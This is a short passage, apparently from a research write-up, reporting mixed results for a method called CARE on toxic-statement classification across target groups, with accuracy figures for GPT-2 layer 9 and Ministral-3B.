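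CARE's results on toxic statements are mixed in the same way. The environments are the groups the statements are about, and 65% of the training statements are about LGBTQ people. On a test set with the eight training groups equally represented, adding the group-specific direction raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.0% for layer 9 of GPT-2. For Ministral-3B, on test sets dominated by one of the seven groups other than LGBTQ people, adding the direction lowered average accuracy from 79.0% to 73.2%.
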